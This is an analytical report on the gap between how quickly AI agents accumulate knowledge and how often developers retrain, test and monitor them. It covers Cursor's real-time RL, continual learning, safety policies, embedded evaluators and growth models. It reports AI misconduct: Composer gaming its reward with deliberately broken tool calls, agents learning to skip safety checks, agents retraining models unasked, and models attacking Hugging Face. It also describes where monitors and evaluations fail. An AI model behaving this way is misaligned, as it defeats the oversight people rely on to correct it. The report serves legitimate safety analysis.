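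Epoch AI's figures show that developers have so far used efficiency gains to train bigger models rather than to shorten training runs. That might change if progress became much faster. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the formula for the best run length would give about six weeks, because developers would gain more by waiting for better methods than by starting a longer run earlier. Davidson's argument also requires that developers can spread a run over enough chips to finish it early. If they can't, retraining would slow progress much more.

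In the simulation without retraining, an improvement takes effect immediately. Davidson says this fits better prompts and tools, and perhaps light fine-tuning. Notes that agents leave for one another also fit. Davidson presents this work as a rough research note in which he has limited confidence, and the month counts depend heavily on his settings.

### A new version every five hours

Developers can shorten the time between updates by training on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the fastest documented cycle, in which Cursor used reinforcement learning to update Composer as often as every five hours. A company working at that speed could release about 320 versions in the 67 days between two of OpenAI's main releases.

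Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' conversations with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they keep Composer's code. It uses these rewards to adjust all the weights, runs tests to make sure the new version isn't worse, and releases it. In a trial with Composer 1.5, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, but they come from real work, which is hard to simulate because people are much less predictable than computers.

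Shorter cycles also keep the training data more current. Training works best on conversations with the same version of the model that Cursor is training, because an older version's successes and mistakes may no longer be typical.

Cursor can retrain this quickly because most of Composer's jobs are short and users usually react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer jobs, with users checking in only every few hours or less often. If an agent works for two days before anyone sees the result, the developer can't train on a user's judgment of it after five hours, however fast its computers are. Feedback will then come less often, but it will be more informative because it will cover a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

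Retraining this quickly does not guarantee that the training improves alignment. Users reward Composer for useful code, so if they like a result it got by skipping a safety check, the next version may skip more checks. Composer also learned to send its tools deliberately broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those cases instead of penalising them. Engineers noticed and changed the reward.

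Few other products are known to work this way. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) says that agents in use mostly stay the same and repeat the same failures until people ship an update. It adds that existing systems meant to improve themselves change only text, such as skill files.

### Why new learning overwrites old

Cursor still updates its model in batches. With continual learning, a model would change its own weights as it worked, leaving almost no time between updates. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new learning to erase old learning.

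Training a model on a new question can make it get an old one wrong. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both set to 1. It answers one question by adding them, which gives the right answer, 2. It answers a new question with *a* alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 1. The model now gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one is 4.

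Training on both questions together would have produced *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, which give the correct answer to both. Developers do the same with real models by mixing old material in with the new. But a large model's knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights, and nobody can retrain it on all of that knowledge after every conversation.

Transformer's article says that to update a model, developers have to retrain it on everything it already knew. One reader objected that developers can continue training from existing weights with only some of the old data, and Cursor's reuse of Kimi K2.5 suggests the reader is right. That still falls far short of learning safely after every task.

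Google has tried changing the model's design. Its Titans system adds a small memory module that adjusts its weights in response to surprising input, while the main model stays fixed. A later approach, Nested Learning, gives a model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information doesn't immediately disturb old knowledge. Google's model built this way forgot less, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than leading models are thought to have. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that it was not a breakthrough. People still had to prepare its data, and Google had not tested whether it could learn new skills in real settings.

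### A model that writes its own lessons

In June 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, MIT) showed that a language model can learn to write useful training material for itself. In the paper's method, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. SEAL trains the model on that list with LoRA, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write similar lists.

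| What the model trained on | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own list, before learning to write lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own list, after learning to write lists (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

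Training on the bare passage achieved almost nothing, so the way the model rewrites information matters a lot. But even with SEAL, the model still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though Zweiger and colleagues had chosen passages that it could understand well when they were in its context. For plain facts like these, giving the model a file to consult still works better than changing its weights.

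SEAL did not solve forgetting either. When the researchers trained the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, although they did not collapse. The method is also slow, because judging each list requires training and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

The "self-adapting" model controls only part of its training. It chooses the material and, in a second experiment with visual puzzles, settings such as the learning rate. People chose the training method and supplied the questions with their correct answers. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a model could in principle rewrite any part of its own learning process, but the study keeps the same restrictions.

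### Who supplies the feedback

If a model's weights change while it works, accumulating knowledge and retraining become one process. An agent that learns a trick in the morning may have it in its weights by the afternoon, and the backlog of knowledge waiting for retraining would almost disappear. Whether that is reassuring depends on who or what rewards the changes.

The SEAL researchers supplied an answer key, while Cursor relies on feedback from its users. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own test questions while it still has the passage in view. This would let it learn from material that comes without questions, but if it misread the passage, its training data and its test questions could contain the same mistake.

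Continual learning could make a habit such as skipping slow safety checks permanent within hours if the feedback consists only of passing tests and a satisfied customer. The developer could not remove the habit by deleting a line from a file, as it can with shared notes. It would have to notice the habit in the model's behavior and train against it, or go back to earlier weights and lose everything useful the model had learned since.

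Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, notes that social media algorithms already adapt to each user in real time. He would welcome continual learning if companies had better incentives, but he fears what a company might do with such fast and personal feedback.

Developers may also have to monitor many versions of a model. Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations. If a thousand customers each had a model that learned from their own work, the developer would have a thousand sets of weights to examine. Someone would have to copy a correction made in one model to the others.

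### Copies beyond the developer's reach

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download and run them, and the developer can't change those copies. Moonshot can publish a better Kimi, but a company that runs Kimi K2.5 on its own machines keeps the old weights until it decides to replace them. Until then, its agents can keep adding to their shared store without any retraining, possibly for years. Other copies may change often. Cursor, for example, frequently trains models built on Kimi, and Cursor rather than Moonshot chooses the feedback used in that training.

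Agents may even retrain an open-weights model without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports controlled experiments in which a coding agent did this when given only an ordinary maintenance task.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

A developer may also stop retraining because it decides that training has become risky. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI slowed its work on leading models in August 2026, after one of them hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

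The release dates show no slowdown. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than average, presumably because OpenAI had done most of the training before the pause. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol within about a month, although Engadget had thought Astra might be its last major model for a while.

In late September OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models, and also stopped evaluating them and letting them use tools. Bloomberg called the pause brief and reported on 17 November that OpenAI had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra came out the same day, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. That gap was about ten days longer than the earlier average. If most of the training for a release happens months beforehand, any larger delay from the pause would show up only in 2027.

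Customers could keep using the models OpenAI had already released. On 2 October, about a week after the second pause began, OpenAI published a guide with advice on running GPT-6 models on long tasks. Agents built on those models could therefore keep adding to their shared notes while OpenAI's training of its most capable models was paused.

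## How often models are evaluated and how long it takes

A developer can test its models between retrainings. If a test shows that agents have picked up a habit such as skipping a safety check, people can delete the note that caused it or take away a tool. How soon they find out depends on how long a test takes to build and run, and how often the developer tests.

### Running a test, building one and repeating it

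An automatic test that already exists may take only minutes or hours. Cursor fits a round of tests into each five-hour update of its Composer model. Work that needs human judgment takes far longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, lists in its *Updates* a 2026 project in which two researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months when an agent has seriously defied its users.

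Evaluation results also take time to publish. The assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had in internal use. It ended on 16 March 2026, and METR published the report 64 days later, on 19 May. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 between those dates.

Building a new test can take even longer, because someone has to invent the tasks, define success and check that the scoring works. If the test compares AI with skilled people, those people also have to attempt the tasks, and faster chips don't shorten that step. Work on a test for a trick can only start after someone has noticed or imagined the trick.

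The time between tests can matter more than the time each test takes. If a developer tests a system every *I* days and each result takes *R* days to arrive, the newest result describes the system as it was between *R* and *I* + *R* days ago. If a one-day test is repeated every week, the newest result is never more than eight days out of date, but if it is repeated only twice a year, the result can be six months out of date.

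### What a test of the model alone can miss

A test score depends on more than the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats it as the output of a function with four inputs:

score = *f*(model, settings, harness, scoring)

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the test and supplies its instructions and tools. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

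The shared store also affects what an agent does, and it changes every day. Suppose a developer tests an agent with an empty store on 100 software tasks, and it runs the slow safety check every time. At a customer's company, an agent built on the same model reads in the shared store that the check takes 40 minutes and never finds anything, so it skips the check. The developer's result applies only to agents with an empty store.

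A shared store can also make a rare event common. Suppose an agent working alone discovers a harmful shortcut once in 10,000 tasks. A test of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of revealing it. But if a company runs 500 agents that each do 20 tasks a day, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds the shortcut on the first day. If that agent writes it to the store, the others no longer have to discover it. The test correctly measured how often agents discover the shortcut on their own, but that rate is a poor predictor of how often they will use it once it is in the store.

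An agent's store can add to its abilities as well as its bad habits. Tests that start every agent with an empty store would not have detected the gains from saved programs and borrowed codes described earlier.

Testing many agents together is harder still. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. She thinks researchers haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest systems well. Ryan Greenblatt helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He admitted afterwards that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

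Testers could copy a customer's store and run automated tests overnight on agents that read the copy, rather than starting from an empty store. But the store may contain private data that the customer won't share, and the developer would have to repeat the work for every customer. Each copy would also start to go out of date the next morning.

### When the rules call for another evaluation

Companies and governments have begun to specify when developers should reassess their models. Voluntary company policies include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. California has a law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

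| Policy or law | When it calls for a new assessment or report | Does accumulated memory or a new tool count? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Every three to six months, and sooner for certain more capable or riskier models | Not by itself |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | For each new leading model, and after a significant change in how people can use an existing one | A major new feature can; growing memory is not mentioned |
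| Google DeepMind (2025) | Regularly, with no fixed interval | Not by itself, though testers should give the model suitable tools |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Before release, at least every six months for a company's most capable models (with exceptions), and after material changes | New tools can; memory is not mentioned |
| California's SB 53 | With each new or substantially modified model; a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Not by itself |
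| New York's RAISE Act | With each new or substantially modified model; a yearly review of the developer's safety framework | Not by itself |

Anthropic's regular assessments, called Risk Reports, describe its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so just before a new report comes out, the previous one may be seven months out of date. Anthropic promises an earlier analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. Because both conditions concern models, neither applies if agents built on an existing model double their stock of useful notes, and what they have learned won't be assessed until the next regular report. Anthropic's own agents get somewhat closer attention, because each report has to cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous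 research.

Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, came closer to counting better tools as a trigger. It called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other methods of getting more out of a model, up from three months previously. Anthropic (2026) explains that it had completed one round of tests three days late and lengthened the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. A developer that tests more often may therefore test less well, unless it hires more testers or automates more of the work.

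OpenAI counts significant new features among the changes that can require new reports. A shared memory for agents might well qualify at launch, but the thousands of notes that agents add over the next six months are not a new feature, however much they change what the agents do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical essay, also faults the framework for giving almost no detail about the tests themselves. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on how it meets the Californian and European rules, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

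The EU code comes closest to covering a growing store of agents' knowledge. Companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples of what could undermine that case include new tools and a material change in how people use the model. A large store could undermine it too, but a company that never looks at what agents have stored is unlikely to have grounds to think this has happened.

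The Californian and New York laws depend more on changes to the model, and an agent's store of knowledge can grow without changing it. California's regular summaries could still reveal what agents inside an AI company have accumulated. Both states also require reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these come only after something has gone wrong.

Google DeepMind relies on a safety margin. It sets an alert level low enough that a model below it should not reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests:

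alert level = danger level − (growth per month × months until the next result)

Suppose the danger level is a score of 80, a model gains 5 points a month, and the next result is due in four months. The alert level is then 60, which leaves a margin of 20 points. If shared notes add another 5 points a month, agents that scored just under 60 reach about 80 after two months, two months before the next result. To set the margin correctly, the company has to forecast what agents will learn as well as what training will add. Even the gains from training are difficult to forecast, and Anthropic said in 2024 that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

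### Tests that AI has outgrown

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long.

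With five tasks, luck has a large effect on the result. If a model completes three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% (a 95% confidence interval). To measure the rate to within 10 percentage points, METR would need almost 100 such tasks. Attempting the additional tasks, at 16 hours each, would take one person about nine months of full-time work, on top of the time needed to design them.

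Ten people could finish in about a month, but the new tasks might not stay difficult for long. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, METR would want 32-hour tasks four months later and 64-hour tasks four months after that, so people would need twice as long to attempt each new set as the last.

AI also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that people can solve completely. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. On the foundation's standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release. Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which leaves almost no room to measure whether a shared store would improve its agents.

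Tests may become outdated even faster. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace of progress doubles, a test that would have stayed useful for a year will stay useful for about six months but take just as long to build.

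Tests that models have outgrown still have some use. For example, a developer can run an old set of simple safety tasks after every update to check that nothing has become worse. But these tests can no longer distinguish a strong system from a stronger one, which a developer needs to do to notice that agents are accumulating skills.

### Watching agents between tests

Software can monitor agents between tests by reading what they do as they work, including each note they add to a shared store. It can then alert a person or block the action, so a note about skipping the safety check could in principle reach a person within minutes. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's efforts to strengthen monitoring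 through every stage of training.

The Decoder reports that in July 2026, OpenAI took at least a week after the first sign of trouble to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. Researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks found several new weaknesses, as did a METR employee who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring earlier in the year.

Even a good monitor can produce more alerts than people can read. Suppose 500 agents write 20 notes each a day, and 10 of those 10,000 notes are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful notes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss one harmful note and produce about 109 alerts, of which nine are real. At five minutes per alert, one person would need more than nine hours a day to review them.

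Companies can use AI to sort the alerts, but its analysis can be unreliable. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they reported that the agents had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

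Automated testing helps with known risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests meant to keep up with more frequent updates, alongside slower expert reviews. These tests can shorten the interval between evaluations from months to days. A developer could also run them on agents that read real stores, if it had permission to use the stores and knew which behaviour to look for.

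### What came of the promise to let evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Evaluators who stay inside a company could follow a problem as it develops, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before its release.

Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access a month later, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer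 data and some details of how its models work.

METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has also named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

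METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, a much broader right than it has under the terms it announced in October. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence.

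Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress by AI itself. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must get a full outside review of any Risk Report from which it removes information that readers need to judge the risk. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold already. But the policy lets Anthropic decide whether it has.

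Outside reviews also arrive late compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. METR published its reviews of two parts of the August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. The second came out four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The delay matters because reviewers find problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey.

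OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)).

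Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week examination of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research group, will have access to a handful of models and to records of earlier training and testing, but their access will not be comparable to an employee's. They can ask for more, and will report publicly what OpenAI refused. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027.

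Six weeks is a little less than the average time between OpenAI's main releases, so OpenAI may release another model before or soon after Transluce finishes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR may be better placed to catch problems early. As ITPro describes them, all four projects examine OpenAI's own models, training and safeguards, so a customer whose agents have spent months building a shared store will have to find someone else to examine it.

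## How wide the gap is in numbers

A simple calculation can estimate, for any assumed pace of learning, how much a customer's knowledge store has gained since the last training or evaluation that could have covered it. The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its most important input. It also favors developers by assuming that each new model and its evaluation deal fully with everything agents had accumulated by the training data cutoff.

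### If agents learn at a steady pace

Say that agents add *r* useful notes a day, that the update interval is *T* days and the lag *L* days, and that each model comes out as soon as its evaluation ends. On that day the model's training data is already *L* days old, so the backlog starts at *rL*. It grows for another *T* days, and just before the next model takes over it reaches

backlog = *r*(*T* + *L*)

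OpenAI's main releases come about two months apart, so 60 days is a reasonable value for *T*. For *L*, 30 days is a low estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the test runs should need only about a day. Most of the time is spent preparing the model, restarting failed runs and checking for cheating. With these values, 500 agents that each save 20 useful notes a day have a backlog of 300,000 notes just after a release and 900,000 just before the next one.

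Releasing models more often cuts the backlog by a smaller fraction when the lag between a model's data cutoff and its release is long. With a 30-day lag, halving the time between releases, *T*, from 60 days to 30 cuts the largest backlog from 90 days of notes to 60, a reduction of a third. With a 150-day lag, the same change cuts it from 210 days to 180, a reduction of a seventh. A developer with that lag couldn't halve the backlog even by releasing a model every hour, because the lag alone accounts for 150 of the 210 days.

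Some notes stop being useful before anyone trains on them. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026), a mathematical model of how people and AI fill online archives, includes a loss in proportion to the archive's size, for example from dead links and obsolete facts. If agents' notes lose a share *δ* of their number each day, the backlog becomes

backlog = (*r*/*δ*)(1 − *e*^(−*δ*(*T* + *L*)))

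At a loss of 1% a day, the 90 days of notes shrink to the equivalent of about 59.

### If knowledge builds on itself

Steady growth is the mild case. If each finding helps agents make further findings, their knowledge might instead double every *D* days. Between the closing of one model's training data and the arrival of the next model, it would then grow by a factor of

2^((*T* + *L*)/*D*)

| Doubling time *D* | *T* = 60, *L* = 30 | *T* = 7, *L* = 30 | *T* = 60, *L* = 150 |
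|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 days | 1.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 30 days | 8 | 2.4 | 128 |
| 14 days | 86 | 6.2 | about 33,000 |
| 7 days | about 7,400 | 39 | about 1 billion |

The size of the gap depends almost entirely on how long the agents' knowledge takes to double. For the same developer over the same 90 days, agents can end up with less than twice the knowledge they had or with thousands of times as much. At a doubling time of 120 days, about 40% of what the agents know is newer than the current model's training data. At 30 days, the figure is 88%.

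Weekly releases cut the growth for fast-learning agents from 7,400-fold to 39-fold. Releasing every five hours, as Cursor does, only reduces it to about 20-fold if the lag stays at 30 days. Most of the remaining growth comes from the lag, and however often the developer retrains, growth can't fall below 2^(*L*/*D*). Cursor's own lag must be far shorter than 30 days, since its whole cycle fits into five hours.

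Nobody has measured *D* for a population of agents, partly because it isn't obvious what to count. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agora* how 13 agents at the chip company Nvidia spent nearly 12 days on one problem, how to set up a new language model using only the weights of older ones. The agents published 1,703 contributions to a common record. Counting from the first contribution, the total doubled about every 27 hours on average. But only 145 contributions were part of the line of work that led to the best method. That method closed 62% of the gap between a random model and a small trained one, so progress on this measure couldn't double again, because only 38% of the gap remained. Zhang and colleagues also note that without a matched comparison, the run doesn't show how much sharing sped up discovery.

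Even a correct measurement of *D* today might not hold for the next 90 days. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, steady doubling is a knife-edge case between growth that fizzles out and growth that speeds up. Their model concerns the efficiency of AI algorithms, but the same equation works for a store of knowledge *K*:

growth per day = *cK*^*φ*

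The exponent *φ* describes how much existing knowledge helps agents find more. If *φ* is 1, doubling the knowledge doubles the number of new findings a day, and *D* stays constant. Every case in the table starts at the same growth rate, about 10% a day, which would double the store in a week if it continued.

| *φ* | Growth over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 0 (old findings don't help) | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 30-fold |
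| 0.8 | about 170-fold |
| 1 (steady doubling) | about 7,400-fold |
| 1.1 | about 4 billion-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, the exponent is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. If agents' knowledge grows similarly, the figure of 7,400 is a large overestimate, even for a population whose knowledge doubles weekly at first. But even with a 30-fold increase, the agents would know far more than they did at the last evaluation.

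### Why METR's doubling times can't stand in for *D*

METR's time horizon measures how long a task models can complete, not how much knowledge agents accumulate, so it is a poor source for *D*. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. More recently, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. Over 90 days, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.4 at the first rate and 1.7 at the second. It would be reassuring if agents' accumulated knowledge grew at these rates.

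METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, so the line rises because developers keep training better models. If every company stopped releasing models, the line would go flat, but agents could keep adding to their stored knowledge for as long as people ran them.

The design of the tests also leaves out accumulated knowledge. METR runs each task six times independently, so an agent can't learn from another attempt. The tasks are self-contained and require no knowledge of a particular company's code, but much of what agents save in practice is that kind of knowledge. Running a thousand agents at once doesn't raise the time horizon either, because METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

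One of the people who developed the horizon measure for METR (2026) says that converting a horizon into a speed of research, and so into a rough value for *D*, would take much richer data, including how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. The measurements are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

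### What could slow the doubling

Faster models shorten *D* only by reducing the time agents spend thinking. If an agent plans for 2 hours and then waits 6 hours for an experiment to finish, a model ten times as fast reduces the cycle from 8 hours to 6.2, so the agent learns about 30% faster. Even an infinitely fast model would still have to wait the 6 hours. In fields like medicine, where an experiment may take months, the agents' speed would hardly matter.

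Computing may also limit how fast agents accumulate knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If doubling agents' knowledge also required doubling their computing, *D* for all agents together would eventually settle near seven months. A single company could go faster for a while by moving chips from other work to its agents.

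Some problems have a limit on how much they can be improved. A program that already runs at half the speed its chip allows can get at most twice as fast, whatever agents learn about it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts for this reason. AI quickly improves the parts of a system that are easy to improve, and the other parts then limit the whole system.

Checking may be the tightest limit. In the Agora run, agents posted 165 verifications, but these covered only 95 pieces of work, about 6% of the total. All the reported verifications succeeded, which may mean that the work was good or that agents picked easy things to verify.

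Automatic scoring removes much of this burden. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents tried to improve the training of a language model, and a set of tests scored every version they produced. All four were using one agent's improvement within six hours after it first appeared. After the 84th hour, 28 of the 32 versions they tested built on training by all four. A group like this could have a short *D* for what its tests measure but a very long *D* for everything else.

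The same company's agents could therefore get better at writing code every week without getting any better at judging which code is safe to release. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI systems, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. An average doubling time would not show that some abilities improve faster than others.

### What could speed it up

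More copies can help if they share what they find. The best-controlled evidence comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents worked on ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with a shared folder for messages and results. The paper compared the teams with the best result from the same number of agents working separately, with the same allowance of moves each.

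| Number of agents | Games solved, working separately | Games solved, sharing findings | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Sharing helped the larger team more, as we would expect if findings build on each other. On one game, 64 separate attempts all failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. In another 2026 study, *CORAL*, 66% of new records on a chip-programming task built on code from a different agent.

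Extending Park's table to 500 agents would be a mistake. All the successes came from four of the 25 games, and Park and colleagues warn that returns may diminish beyond five agents. The team of five wrote about three times as much text as the team of three. With a small budget, separate agents did better because teams first have to coordinate. On a set of programming tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was best, a pair that communicated did no better than two agents working separately.

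Having many agents may add nothing without good checking. *Superminds Test* (2026) put questions to a large online society of AI agents. On the 35 questions that drew any comments, the agents' discussions got 8.6% right, while leading models working alone got 14.3% to 20.0%. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few questions, but there was no sign that the discussions helped.

Agents may also ignore opportunities that look hopeless in their records. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of 16 agents had jobs to finish and two resources to choose from. One had become usable again, but the report the agents saw still showed no successes there. None of them tried it unless their instructions explained that it could recover, and even then, how often they tried it depended heavily on the report's layout. A store that lists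 old failures could slow agents down in the same way.

Sharing across companies might matter more than adding copies within one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models improvement in AI research with a number *R*, which compares how much each gain helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Gains grow from one cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below. For example, if each gain at a company produces 0.7 of a further gain there, the company's *R* is 0.7 and its gains fade. If two such companies share, and each gain also produces 0.4 of a further gain at the other company, their combined *R* is 1.1 and the gains grow.

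Burtsev's model also shows why a shared store could have a much shorter doubling time than AI development as a whole. If a gain takes *τ* days to return as better research, its effect can't double in less than

*τ* × ln 2 / ln *R*

however much research goes on in the meantime. When gains have to pass through a new model, *τ* might be 90 days, and with an *R* of 2 the shortest possible doubling time is also 90 days. Agents can read a note the day another agent writes it, which reduces the limit to a day. The hard part is keeping *R* above 1. In Liu's chains, for example, agents received notes at once, but the notes stopped improving after about five lives.

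### Whether trouble requires a ratio of 100,000

Pope's estimate that culture moved 100,000 times faster than genes compares two speeds, whereas the growth factors above compare amounts of knowledge at two dates. If models are retrained every 60 days, agents would match his ratio by adding as much knowledge in about 52 seconds as retraining adds in 60 days. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 2,600 tokens in that time, or a few pages of text. Five hundred agents could write a shelf of books, but it is hard to believe the books would add as much knowledge as two months of training at a leading company.

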